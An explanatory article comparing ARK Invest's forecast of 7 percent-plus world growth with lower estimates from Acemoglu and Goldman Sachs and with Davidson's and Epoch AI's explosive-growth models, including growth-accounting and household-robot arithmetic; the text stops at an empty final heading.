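# Brett Winton's growth forecasts compared with explosive-growth models and skeptical economists

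## What the growth forecasts measure and how far apart they are

The world economy has grown by roughly 3 percent a year for more than a century. Forecasts of how much artificial intelligence (AI) will raise that rate range from about a tenth of a percentage point a year to nearly thirty points. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, expects a very small increase. The investment bank Goldman Sachs published a larger estimate in 2023. Brett Winton, chief futurist at ARK Invest, an investment firm that focuses on disruptive technologies, forecasts growth of more than 7 percent a year in the second half of this decade. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked in 2021 how likely it is that growth will exceed 30 percent a year, which he calls explosive growth. Epoch AI, a research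 institute that studies trends in AI, has built a model of the economy in which growth reaches 30 percent a year.

Two of these forecasts use the figure 7 percent, one for a total increase in output and the other for annual growth. In March 2023 Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, could raise annual world output by a total of 7 percent, or almost $7 trillion, over ten years. A newsletter article, ARK Invest's *Technology Could Cause A Transformational Acceleration In Economic Growth* (2024), forecast average growth of 7 percent a year over the current business cycle. Winton repeated the forecast in a 2026 talk, ARK Invest's *Big Ideas Great Acceleration*, giving an average of "more than 7%" for the second half of the decade. Krasnova, covering the firm's *Big Ideas 2026* report for the business site Oninvest,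 gives the rate as 7.3 percent by 2030.

Spread evenly over ten years, Goldman's 7 percent comes to about 0.7 of a percentage point of extra growth a year. ARK's forecast comes to about 4 points a year, nearly six times as much.

### Terms and growth accounting

Real GDP is the market value of what an economy produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. Gross world product (GWP) is real GDP summed over all countries. Both leave out household production, meaning unpaid work such as driving oneself or cleaning one's home. This omission matters for ARK's forecast because part of the projected growth comes from households paying for robots and driverless taxis to do this work.

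A percentage point measures the difference between two percentages. If growth rises from 3 percent to 4 percent, it has risen by one percentage point, even though the growth rate is a third higher.

The most confusing term is "productivity." Labor productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that the amounts of labor and capital do not explain, and it reflects better methods, organization, and technology. Acemoglu (2024) points out in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* that some commentators mean labor productivity and others mean TFP. Goldman's headline figure is for labor productivity and Acemoglu's is for TFP, so the two would differ somewhat even if Goldman and Acemoglu expected the same future.

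The growth-accounting identity connects the two:

output growth = TFP growth + (capital's share of income × capital growth) + (labor's share of income × labor growth)

Suppose owners of capital receive 40 percent of all income and workers receive 60 percent. In one year, TFP grows by 1 percent, the stock of capital by 3 percent and hours worked by 1 percent. Output then grows by 1 + (0.4 × 3) + (0.6 × 1) = 2.8 percent. Since hours grow by 1 percent, output per hour grows by about 1.8 percent. Productivity growth is therefore 1 percent if measured by TFP and about 1.8 percent if measured by output per hour. The second figure is higher because the amount of capital per hour worked also grows.

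The identity also explains why Acemoglu gives separate numbers for TFP and GDP. The better-known number is a rise in US TFP of at most 0.66 percent over ten years. Better technology usually attracts investment, and the extra capital raises output further. With the 40 percent capital share from the example, GDP would rise by about 0.92 percent if the capital stock also grew by 0.66 percent, and by 1.1 percent if it grew as fast as output. Acemoglu's range for GDP is 0.93 to 1.16 percent, rising to as much as 1.56 percent if AI sets off an investment boom like those that followed earlier automation.

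Forecasts that extend beyond the first decade need to distinguish a level effect, which raises output once before growth returns to its old rate, from a growth effect, which is a lasting rise in the rate itself. In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2025) summarizes a calculation by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek that includes both. They suppose that AI makes people who do cognitive work 30 percent more productive and that such work makes up 60 percent of the economy. This produces a level effect of 18 percent, which takes ten years to arrive. Without AI, productivity growth of 1.5 percent a year would raise output by about a third over twenty years. With the level effect, output rises by nearly 60 percent. If AI also speeds up innovation enough to add a lasting percentage point to annual growth, output nearly doubles.

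Goldman's 7 percent and Acemoglu's roughly 1 percent are level effects, one-time increases in GDP that raise growth only while they are happening. Winton forecasts a growth effect, a change in what he calls the "equilibrium level" of GDP growth. Davidson and Epoch AI go further and describe economies in which the growth rate keeps rising for a time because AI helps produce more and better AI.

### The forecasts on one scale

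The last column of the table shows output after ten years under each forecast, with today's output set to 100. Without a boost from AI, growth of 3 percent a year would bring it to about 134.

| Forecaster | Headline figure | What it measures | Region | Period | Output after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | At most 0.66% in total | Level of TFP | US | Ten years | About 136 |
| Hatzius and colleagues (Goldman Sachs) | 7% in total | Level of GDP | World | Ten years, once adoption is widespread | About 144 |
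| ARK Invest (Winton) | More than 7% a year | Growth of real GDP | World | Second half of the 2020s | About 197 |
| Epoch AI | 30% a year | Growth of GWP | World | Reached by 2035 | About 1,380 |
| Davidson | More than 30% a year | Growth of GWP | World | At some point before 2100 | More than 1,380 |

On this scale, Goldman and Acemoglu are only eight index points apart, while ARK is more than fifty points above Goldman. The differences among forecasts below 200 are small compared with the explosive-growth figures. However, several of the conversions are rough, and some favor one side.

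Acemoglu's entry mixes two regions. It takes a US gain, using the GDP range and not the TFP figure, and applies it to a world economy growing at 3 percent. The US grows more slowly than that. Goldman Sachs' *What Is the US Economy’s Potential Growth Rate?* (2025) puts the country's potential growth at about 2.1 percent a year for 2025 to 2029. Ten years at that rate would take US output from 100 to 123, and Acemoglu's gain would make it 124 or 125. Goldman's 2023 estimate for the US, just under 1.5 points of extra labor productivity growth a year, would make it about 142 if hours worked did not change. Measured in one country, then, the bank and the professor are some 17 points apart, about twice the gap in the table. (The 2.1 percent may already contain a little growth from AI, so the 142 could count some of it twice.)

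The bigger gap arises because Goldman's two headline numbers are hard to reconcile. Hatzius and colleagues put the worldwide gain at 1.4 points of productivity growth a year for ten years, which compounds to about 15 percent more output, twice the 7 percent they announced. A later article, Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*, gives 15 percent as the most that AI could add to world GDP in the long run. Using that figure would raise Goldman's entry from 144 to about 155. Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani, the economists behind both estimates, expect the net effect to be smaller because their ordinary forecasts already assume some technological progress and underlying productivity growth has been slowing.

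The forecasts also differ in timing. Goldman's ten years begin only when about half of businesses have adopted generative AI. The Financial Times column *How to get big numbers when predicting AI's effect on growth* notes that the predicted boom is over "a decade", but "not the one starting now". ARK's forecast starts at once but runs for only about five years, which would take output to 140, against 116 at the old rate. The 197 in the table extends ARK's 7 percent growth for another five years, which seems fair because Winton expects a lasting change in the growth rate. Epoch AI's modelled economy reaches 30 percent growth by 2035, so the 1,380 is the level of output after a decade at that rate, not a forecast for 2036.

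Starting from 3 percent growth makes little difference to the result. Goldman Sachs' *The global economy forecast to post sturdy growth in 2026* put world growth at 2.8 percent for the year, and ten years at that rate would turn 100 into 132 instead of 134.

The differences grow much larger over longer periods. In the *Financial Times* column *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, Harford (2025) calculates what the rates would mean for someone who becomes a parent at 30. At 7 percent a year, the children could grow up to be about eight times richer than their parents. At 20 percent, a rate Epoch AI has also discussed, Harford's figure is about 500 times, but this rounds growth up to three doublings a decade, and exact compounding gives about 240. At the old 3 percent, it would be less than two and a half times.

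### How firmly each forecaster holds the number

Of the headline figures in the table, only Winton's is a forecast in the everyday sense, a statement of what he thinks will happen by a given date. Acemoglu's 0.66 percent is an upper bound, which falls to 0.53 percent once he allows for tasks that will be hard for AI to learn.

Goldman's 1.5-point figure describes a scenario in which generative AI lives up to its promise and businesses adopt it widely. Hatzius and colleagues considered it too uncertain to include in the bank's baseline forecasts. Goldman later added AI to those forecasts, but with much smaller effects: 0.4 of a point of extra US growth by 2034, 0.3 in other developed markets and 0.2 in the more advanced emerging ones.

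The 30 percent figures need even more careful reading. Epoch AI's model produces its figure under default settings, and Cunningham quotes its lead author, Ege Erdil, as saying that he does not personally predict average US growth of 30 percent over the next ten years. Davidson uses 30 percent as a threshold for a kind of growth that no economy has sustained, and his forecast is the probability of crossing it. Acemoglu and Johnson (2023), in *Rebalancing AI*, cite "a supposed 10 percent chance" of such growth as an example of industry insiders' excitement. Someone who gives explosive growth a one-in-ten chance can still think Goldman's number, or even Acemoglu's, is the likelier outcome, but would find it much harder to justify ignoring the possibility.

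### Where ARK stands among other forecasts

These five can be compared with the fourteen forecasts in Cunningham's collection, published between March 2023 and September 2025. Each gives an estimate of extra growth per year. Ten are between 0.07 and 1.5 percentage points, including those from economists at the International Monetary Fund, the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. Two are somewhat higher, at 2.5 points from the Bank for International Settlements and 2.8 from Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. The other two are much higher, at 18 points from a paper by Korinek and Donghyun Suh on AI that can do all human work, and 30 from Epoch AI.

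ARK's forecast is not in the collection. Its 4 extra points would fall in the gap between 2.8 and 18, above every estimate that treats AI as a powerful but ordinary technology and far below those that assume machines can replace human labor altogether. Winton's position is unusual because it requires AI and its companion technologies to raise growth more than electricity or the personal computer did, without coming close to explosive growth.

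The figures in the list use different units, so small differences between them are not reliable. The 18 and the 30 are total growth rates. The extra growth is about 2 points lower for Korinek and Suh, whose 18 percent is roughly ten times their starting rate, and about 3 points lower for Epoch AI. Acemoglu's 0.07 is for TFP and comes from an earlier version of the paper, while Goldman's 1.5 is for labor productivity. Adjusting for these differences would still leave a large gap between the 2.8 and the 18.

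More recent work by economists includes higher estimates, which narrow the gap. The MIT Stone Center's online calculator, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, compares estimates that use much the same formula with different inputs. In November 2026 it listed TFP growth of 0.07 points a year for Acemoglu and 0.68 for Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, about ten times as much. It also listed three scenarios from a 2026 paper by Korinek, Charles Jones and three co-authors, at 0.12, 0.51 and 2.10 points a year up to 2030. The highest is closer to ARK's forecast than it looks, because it too is a figure for TFP, not GDP. Korinek and colleagues put labor's share of income at 60 percent. If capital kept pace with output, 2.1 points of TFP growth would become about 3.5 points of GDP growth, not far below the 4 that Winton expects. But they label that scenario "extreme", while something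 like it is Winton's central case.

Economists have mostly left ARK out of their comparisons. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, which plots nine forecasts as paths for US GDP, also omits it. (Its chart applies Epoch AI's world growth rate to the US economy, the reverse of the mixing in Acemoglu's entry above.) Journalists have been more willing to include ARK. When Acemoglu's paper came out in 2024, FT Alphaville, the *Financial Times*' finance blog, compared it with Goldman's 7 percent over ten years and ARK's 7 percent a year, and called ARK's its "personal favourite", with a dancing emoji. The following year, Harford's column placed ARK's forecast between Acemoglu's and Epoch AI's. Winton and the economists do not appear to have responded to one another in print.

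## How Winton and ARK arrive at 7 percent growth

ARK supports its forecast in two ways. It argues that faster growth is the next step in a pattern that goes back 2,000 years, and it estimates how much specific technologies, such as driverless taxis and household robots, could add to GDP.

### The historical pattern

In its 2024 newsletter, ARK Invest measures growth by how long world output takes to increase tenfold. This time gets shorter in each era, which ARK credits to inventions such as a heavier plow, the steam engine, electricity and the computer. The last column gives the equivalent annual growth rate, which is 10^(1/T) − 1 for a tenfold time of T years.

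| Era | Years for output to grow tenfold | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1 to 1000 | 16,500 | 0.014% |
| 1000 to 1500 | 1,600 | 0.14% |
| Enlightenment and first industrial revolution | 720 | 0.32% |
| Second industrial revolution | 150 | 1.5% |
| Since about 1950 | 65 | 3.6% |
| ARK's forecast through 2030 | About 30 | 8.0% |

Growth of 7 percent a year would take 34 years to multiply output by ten, so ARK's 30 is presumably a round number.

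A doubling of the growth rate is not unusual in this record. The rate rose about tenfold between the first two eras and nearly fivefold between the two industrial revolutions, while ARK's forecast requires it to rise only 2.2 times. ARK accuses the official forecasters, who expect growth to stay near 3 percent, of implying that the world is entering a new dark age. But ARK is comparing historical rates averaged over decades or centuries with a forecast averaged over about seven years. The table is better evidence for much faster growth at some point than for faster growth by 2030.

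ARK estimated the date of the acceleration by fitting a line to the data. The horizontal axis of its chart is "log years until 2050," the logarithm of the number of years left before 2050, so the stretch from 1,000 years before 2050 to 100 years before takes up as much room as the stretch from 100 years to 10. ARK chose the scaling that best fitted the data. It admits that this choice is "doing a lot of the work" and that slight changes to the fit could move the date.

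The vertical axis matters too. In the later chart that Winton (2026) presents in *ARK Big Ideas 2026*, it is also logarithmic. A straight line on two logarithmic scales is a power law:

growth rate = C ÷ (2050 − year)^b

Here C is a constant and b is the steepness of the line. As the year approaches 2050, the growth rate rises without limit. This is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising until the formula breaks down at a finite date. Davidson's case for explosive growth draws on similar models. Output also becomes infinite in 2050, but only if b is 1 or more. With an ordinary vertical scale, the growth rate would rise more slowly, but still without limit.

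If b is 1, for example, the tenfold time halves whenever the number of years left halves. A tenfold time of 30 years in 2027 would fall to 15 years in 2038 and 7.5 years in 2044, which means growth of 17 and then 36 percent a year. The line would cross Davidson's 30 percent threshold in about 2043. ARK's forecast stops at 2030, but anyone who trusts the line that far needs a reason to stop trusting it soon afterwards.

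Historical data cannot determine the end date either. The year 500 is 1,550 years from 2050 and 1,560 years from 2060, and these distances are almost the same on a logarithmic scale. But 2027 is only 23 years from 2050 and 33 from 2060, so moving the end date from 2050 to 2060 would cut growth in 2027 from 8 percent to about 5.5 percent if the line otherwise stayed the same.

Winton's 2026 chart starts in 100,000 BC and counts the years until 2030. Its sources include data from Open Philanthropy, Davidson's former employer. If the chart were read as a power law, it would imply infinite growth in 2030, so Winton's 7.3 percent forecast must come from something other than that power law.

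### Four ways technology could raise growth

In the 2026 talk that ARK Invest published, Winton uses robotaxis, or driverless taxis, to illustrate four effects of a disruptive technology. Companies invest more, moving idle cash into vehicles, data centers and software. The new equipment also earns a higher return than the old, because ARK expects each robotaxi to cover eight times as many miles as a private car.

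Unpaid work then becomes paid work. At normal wages, the driving that Americans do for themselves would cost more than $4 trillion a year. Passengers would pay robotaxi companies a fraction of that sum, and those payments would count toward GDP. Finally, passengers would have time to do something else. Winton thinks they will probably watch Netflix, and he counts that as a gain to the economy because they pay for it.

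Winton estimates that investment alone could add 1.9 percentage points to annual growth over the next decade. Adding this to the 3.1 percent growth that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts gives 5 percent. The other three effects would have to add 2.3 points to reach 7.3 percent.

The 1.9 points would require a great deal of investment. With capital's share of income at 40 percent, as in the earlier growth-accounting example, the capital stock would have to grow 4.75 points a year faster than it otherwise would (0.4 × 4.75 = 1.9). If it had been growing by 3 percent a year, it would have to grow by almost 8 percent a year for ten years. The required increase would be smaller if the capital were unusually productive. Winton expects investment on a record scale, larger relative to the economy than the railroad boom of the nineteenth century.

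### The household robot

Winton's most detailed example is a humanoid robot that does the housework. The average American homeowner pays $2,600 a year for home upkeep and does another $65,000 worth of unpaid work, valued at average wages. In his slides, Winton estimates how much the household would contribute to GDP each year once it had a robot.

| Item | Dollars a year | Is the activity new? |
|---|---|---|
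| Price of the robot, spread over five years | 20,000 | No, it replaces the owner's housework |
| Running costs for work that replaces paid services | 3,600 | No |
| Paid work that the owner does in half of the freed time | 31,000 | Yes |
| Running costs for chores that nobody did before | 7,100 | Yes |
| Total | 61,700 | |

The slides round this to $62,000. In the talk, Winton uses $60,000 and calls it a "more than 30-fold" increase, but $60,000 is about 23 times the original $2,600. A thirtyfold increase would give $78,000.

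The estimate for the whole economy is sounder. A robot in each of the country's 90 million owner-occupied homes would add about $5.6 trillion to GDP, which Winton rounds up to $6 trillion, or 20 percent. If 80 percent of those homes got one within five years, GDP would end up about 15 percent higher. That would add 2.8 percentage points to annual growth, enough to raise it from 2–3 percent to 5–6 percent, as Winton says.

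Half of this gain depends on homeowners spending half of their free hours in paid jobs. If they took all the time as leisure, the boost would shrink to about 1.4 points a year. Employers would also have to want the extra hours of human work while capable robots were on sale for $100,000. Winton also suggests that households could pay for the robot by giving up their car, in which case at least part of the $20,000 would replace spending on the car.

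Even if every assumption held, the boost to growth would end once 80 percent of homes had a robot, so the robots would produce a level effect rather than the growth effect Winton forecasts. The United States accounts for only about a quarter of world output at market prices, so 2.8 points of US growth would add about 0.7 of a point to world growth. Other countries could add to that by buying robots as quickly, but the time a robot saves is worth less where wages are low.

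Adoption is a bigger problem. Reaching 80 percent of those homes in five years would take 72 million robots. ARK Invest (2026) estimates in its robotics slides that a little over 2,000 humanoid robots have been sold worldwide so far. In his talk, Winton places the investment in humanoids in the 2030s, and ARK expects Tesla's Optimus robot to reach human-level ability only around 2030. Household robots can therefore add very little to growth in this decade. This weakens the 2024 newsletter's claim that robots and robotaxis alone could deliver almost all of the acceleration, and means that more of it would have to come from robotaxis, data centers and software.

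Winton has evidence that people are adopting AI quickly. According to Business Observer's *Big ideas percolate at St. Pete tech events* (2026), he told an audience in May that AI chatbots were spreading almost twice as fast as the internet had, and that about a fifth of smartphone users already had one. But a chatbot needs no new hardware, and manufacturers can't build robots as fast as people can download chatbots.

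### Paid and unpaid housework

The robot example also shows why GDP can rise faster than living standards. Suppose two neighbors who clean their own homes start paying each other to do it. GDP rises by both payments, although the homes are no cleaner.

In Winton's example, $23,600 of the new total pays for upkeep that was happening anyway. GDP already included $2,600 of that, and the other $21,000 is existing work that GDP starts to count. That $21,000 is more than a third of the $59,000 increase, or about one of the 2.8 percentage points of extra growth.

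Winton points out that GDP also misses some real benefits, such as the leisure hours that people gain and a better-kept home. He also argues that railroads moved unpaid activity into GDP in the same way, by replacing unpaid walking and riding with paid travel. If so, past growth rates include some of this shift too, and comparing them with ARK's forecast is fair in principle. But 7 percent growth achieved partly in this way would not make people 7 percent richer every year. It is also not closely comparable with the estimates from Goldman Sachs and Acemoglu, which concern work that GDP already includes.

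### How the forecast developed

ARK's forecast grew out of a white paper, *Disruptive Innovation* (Winton 2019), that gave no figure for GDP growth. Winton scored sixteen past technologies from 1 to 10 by how many economic historians consider them transformative. Steam and electricity scored 10, and the internet scored 6. He then gave fourteen current technologies the scores he thought future historians would give them, and assumed that each would follow the same 35-year cycle. Adding the cycles together produced a wave of innovation three times as high as any before it, peaking around 2028.

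The height of the wave depends heavily on those scores. The sixteen older technologies arrived over more than two centuries and total 62 points, while ARK's fourteen arrived between 1986 and 2015 and total 48. Blockchain has the highest score of ARK's fourteen, 7, ahead of the neural networks behind modern AI. Winton called the comparisons crude and acknowledged that technologies spread at different speeds. By 2026 he had made AI the center of the forecast and thought it could matter more than electricity.

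The growth figure appeared in *Big Ideas 2024*, where Winton (2024) suggested that world growth could rise from 3 percent a year to more than 7. ARK Invest gave the period as "the next 7 years," which means 2024 through 2030. The 2026 slides show 7.3 percent next to the year 2030. If that is the rate reached in 2030, it is a much weaker forecast than an average of 7 percent. Growth that climbed in equal steps from 3.1 percent in 2026 to 7.3 percent in 2030 would average only 5.2 percent. Winton's talk, however, clearly refers to an average. (Business Observer turned the figure into a total increase of 7.3 percent by 2030, which would be slower growth than the world has now.)

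Cathie Wood, ARK's chief executive, makes bolder claims than Winton. ARK's fund website cites her forecast of 7 to 8 percent growth over the next decade. In August 2026 she wrote on X that the spread of AI is "likely to push real GDP growth per year toward double digit territory." Her evidence was ARK's estimate that AI models had processed 25 times as many tokens, or chunks of text, as a year earlier. In *Elon Musk Says, "The AI Riptide Is Already Underway"*, Tiarsmith (2026) notes that, by ARK's own research, the cost of running the models fell by more than 90 percent over a similar period. At less than a tenth of the price, 25 times as many tokens would cost less than 2.5 times as much.

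Tiarsmith also found a lower forecast from Wood of 6 to 8 percent growth before adjusting for inflation. Wood derives it from productivity growth of 5 to 7 percent and labor-force growth of about 1 percent. These add up to 6 to 8 percent, so the forecast implies almost no inflation.

ARK earns fees from funds that invest in the technologies it expects to transform the economy. The web page with Wood's forecast promotes those funds, and Winton's talk moves directly from GDP to investment advice. His slides project that the market value of innovative companies will grow by 35 percent a year through 2030 while the value of all other companies shrinks by 4 percent a year. ARK tells skeptical investors that today's boom, unlike the one in 2000, rests on real demand, with data centers running near capacity. That is a reasonable reply to the claim that AI stocks are a bubble, but it does not show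 that world growth will double. Although ARK's commercial interest does not make the forecast wrong, it is a good reason to check the assumptions, and several in the robot example are generous.

### Growth since 2024

World growth has not sped up so far. It was 3.3 percent in 2024, according to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook, October 2025* (2025). In *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃*, Hou (2026) reports that the IMF now puts growth at 3.5 percent for 2025 and forecasts 3.1 percent for 2026 and 3.4 percent for 2027. Conflict in the Middle East and higher energy prices have held growth back in 2026, while AI investment has supported it.

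If world output grew by an average of 7 percent a year from 2024 through 2030, it would rise by 61 percent in total. If 2026 turns out as the IMF expects, output will have grown by about 10 percent in the first three years. Growth would then have to average 9.9 percent a year from 2027 through 2030, or 12 percent a year from 2028 if 2027 also matched the IMF's forecast. Wood's double-digit figure is close to what the 2024 forecast now requires. Winton's later version, which covers only 2026 through 2030, requires 8 percent a year from 2027, or 9.6 percent from 2028 if 2027 matches the IMF's forecast.

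The latest US figures look stronger. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports growth at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second. But quarterly growth is erratic. Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) shows it rising from 0.1 percent at the start of 2025 to 4 percent one quarter later, then falling to 0.2 percent by the end of that year. The IMF expects US growth of 2.3 percent in both 2026 and 2027.

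AI's clearest contribution to GDP so far comes from investment in building it. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*, by Rubinton and Patro (2026) of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that 37 percent of US workers were using generative AI by August 2025. It says that AI is already affecting GDP through the investment boom, but that its effect on productivity is still disputed.

Imports make that boom hard to measure. When an American company buys a foreign-made server, statisticians add the purchase to investment and subtract it as an import, so it adds nothing to US GDP. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports that economists at the Federal Reserve estimated AI spending contributed 0.73 percentage points to the first quarter's 2.1 percent growth in 2026. Imported equipment reduced that contribution. Harici, a Turkish news site, reports that net imports of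 computers and parts alone subtracted 0.45 percentage points.

In the third quarter, AI investment and AI-related imports roughly canceled out, as the economist Menzie Chinn calculated in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) cites an estimate that imports of AI equipment took 1.5 points off US growth in that quarter. The net effect is smaller, because the same equipment also adds to GDP as investment. By contrast, the investment firm Apollo's *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth*, which emphasizes investment, credits AI with about 1.3 points of the roughly 2 percent economic growth over three quarters.

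The import problem doesn't affect world growth, because one country's imports are another's exports. For example, the IMF expects South Korea to grow by 3.3 percent this year, partly because of foreign demand for its chips. World growth is therefore a better test of ARK's forecast than US growth, and it remains close to its old rate.

Winton argued in a 2019 paper that transformative technologies slow the economy at first, because businesses have to rebuild around them. Electrification slowed the economy for more than a decade before it raised productivity across manufacturing in the 1920s. By that reasoning, three years of ordinary growth do not rule out a later surge. But Winton now counts heavy investment as a source of growth from the beginning. His forecast also leaves little time for a slow start because it is an average, so each year at 3 percent raises the growth rate needed in the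 remaining years.

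## Davidson's and Epoch AI's case for explosive growth

ARK's historical argument extends a curve of past growth. The case for explosive growth starts from a similar curve but also tries to explain why growth accelerated for so long, why the acceleration stopped and how AI could restart it. Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), written for Open Philanthropy, sets out the argument at length.

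### People, ideas and output

For most of history, an economy that produced more could feed more people. More people had more ideas, such as better ways to farm, and those ideas raised output again. Everyone can use the same idea at once, while only one person can use a given shovel. Doubling the number of workers and shovels therefore doubles output, and better ideas raise it further. Each round of growth made the next one faster, which would explain why growth speeds up from era to era in ARK's historical table.

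The loop ended around 1880, when people in the richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. Extra output then made people richer instead of increasing the population. Output per person in the United States has grown at a steady rate of about 2 percent a year since.

AI that could do any job would restore the loop. Companies can't manufacture people, but they could use extra output to build more AI workers, which would produce more output and more ideas. Davidson argues that growth should then speed up again, as it did before 1880.

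Some of the best evidence for the old loop comes from the economist Michael Kremer's comparison of five regions, from Eurasia to Flinders Island near Tasmania, that had been isolated from one another since about 10,000 years ago. By 1500, their ranking by technology exactly matched their ranking by original population. But five regions make a small sample, and most papers on very long-run growth describe a single jump around the industrial revolution rather than a steady acceleration. Estimates of ancient output are too rough to show which description is right.

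Forecasters also cannot simply extend the historical curve. In an article for Open Philanthropy, David Roodman fitted a hyperbolic model to world output since 10,000 BC. The model fits well, but its output becomes infinite in about 2047, give or take 16 years. Roodman recalls that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted the same kind of model to population, which became infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. The population growth rate instead peaked in 1968 and has since halved.

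Growth since 1990 has also been slower than Roodman's model suggests. Davidson notes that models of this kind typically put today's growth at about 7 percent a year, which is roughly ARK's forecast and more than twice the actual rate. Starting the curve from actual recent growth delays the predicted explosive growth by about 40 years.

### When growth accelerates

New ideas get harder to find, so more research does not guarantee faster growth. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a review for Epoch AI, use two equations to work out when the loop is strong enough:

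output = A × K^β

growth rate of A = constant × I^λ ÷ A^φ

A is TFP, which rises as people find new ideas. K is capital, including the machines that run AI, and I is the amount of research. The exponent β measures how much extra capital raises output. A low λ means that extra researchers mostly get in each other's way, and a high φ means that ideas quickly become harder to find. Growth accelerates if

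λ/φ + β > 1

Suppose capital and research both grow by 10 percent a year. For the US economy, economists estimate λ/φ at about 0.32, so productivity can keep growing by 3.2 percent a year. If machines do all the work, β is about 1, because doubling the machines doubles output. Output then grows by 3.2 + 10 = 13.2 percent, which allows capital and research to grow even faster.

People still do much of the work today, so capital's share of income, β, is only 40 percent in the earlier example. At that share, increasing capital and research by 10 percent would raise output by only 3.2 + 4 = 7.2 percent. That is too little to keep both growing by 10 percent, so growth slows. Diminishing returns to research therefore do not rule out explosive growth, provided that AI pushes β above 0.68.

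Cheap AI workers could bring growth to 30 percent even without new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate from the computing power of the human brain that the hardware for one AI worker would cost about $15,000. At that price, an economy that invested a fifth of its output could grow by 30 percent a year. But the brain estimate is very uncertain. If an AI worker needed ten times as much computing power, the economy would have to invest everything it produced. Chip prices were halving about every two and a half years, which would offset a tenfold difference in a little over eight years. The $15,000 estimate also leaves out the cost of robot bodies.

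### How likely Davidson thinks it is

Davidson puts the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10 percent. He multiplies a chance of more than 30 percent that someone develops sufficiently advanced AI in time by a chance of more than a third that such AI leads to explosive growth. An appendix gives a less cautious figure of about 30 percent. For anyone now sure that the AI will arrive, only the second factor applies, and growth could well stay below 30 percent a year.

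Davidson is just as open to slower growth. Without such AI, he expects economic growth to decline as the population, and with it the number of researchers, grows more slowly.

Davidson also doubted that explosive growth would come before about 2040. The economist William Nordhaus had run seven tests for early signs of it in US data. Five showed none, and the other two suggested it was about a century away. However, the data ended in 2014, before the rise of today's AI.

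Erdil and Besiroglu are more optimistic and give about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They consider nine objections, including regulation, which Benjamin Jones, an economist who reviewed Davidson's report, had raised as a possible limit. They think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth because a technology this valuable would be hard to hold back. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers got both out, and by the 1840s Britain had given up the bans.

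### Epoch AI's simulated economy

In 2025 Epoch AI built the feedback loop into a computer model called GATE. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), explains that investment pays for chips and for research into better chips and software. More computing power lets AI do a larger share of work tasks and supports more AI workers. The AI workers produce output together with people and ordinary capital, and some of that output pays for more computing power. An imaginary planner chooses the level of investment that makes people as well off as possible over time.

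Growth in the model speeds up long before AI can do every task. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, under the default settings, annual growth can exceed 20 percent when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. Annual growth passes 30 percent when AI has automated somewhere between 50 and 70 percent of tasks.

They also tested the model with three assumptions that slow growth: AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure how much work AI will ever be able to do, and displaced workers never find other jobs. With all three, growth was 12 percent a year at 40 percent automation, about as fast as East Asian economies grew at their twentieth-century peak. Explosive growth came only around full automation.

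The dates are much less believable than the general pattern. In the default run, the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely. In Empiricrafting's podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the hosts said the number nearly made them fall out of their chairs. The planner also invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output and fifty times the $500 billion commitment to OpenAI's Stargate data centers.

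Potlogea and Ho take this as some evidence that the world is investing too little in AI. But unlike real investors, the planner in the default run knows that enough computing power will eventually automate every task. Even with the brake for uncertainty, full automation always turns out to be possible. GATE is therefore more useful for studying how growth would respond to automation than for judging whether AI will ever automate everything.

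Epoch AI's announcement of the model, *GATE* (2025), advises against treating the results as precise predictions. The model leaves out the robots that AI would need for physical work, which biases its growth projections upward. It also leaves out progress in other technologies, which biases them downward.

Ege Erdil, who led the work on GATE, has given much more cautious forecasts than the model's default run. In a 2025 podcast with Matthew Barnett, when both were at Epoch AI, Erdil's median estimate was that growth would first exceed 5 percent for a couple of years in a row in about 35 years, around 2060. Barnett's was 10 to 15 years. Erdil also expected AI that could do any remote job to take about 30 years. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, far earlier than the 2025 estimate but still long after 2027.

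### Faster loops in software and factories

Some AI researchers think GATE's projections are too conservative, because AI could improve its own software without waiting for more chips or a larger economy. Davidson's work in 2025 and 2026 has focused on this kind of automated AI research and on rapid industrial expansion.

In a software loop with a fixed number of chips, better software is the only way to get more AI researchers. Under the idea-production equation, progress then accelerates only if λ/φ for software is above 1, because capital isn't growing. The figure for the whole US economy, 0.32, would be far too low, but some technologies have much higher figures. *GATE* uses an estimate of 5.2 for computer hardware, taken from Davidson's earlier work. Even an accelerating software loop would make AI more capable without necessarily making the economy grow much faster.

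The industrial loop relates more directly to GDP. Robots and automated factories would build more robots and factories, and growth would depend on how quickly they doubled in number. A doubling time of 2.6 years means 30 percent growth a year.

### The bottleneck objection

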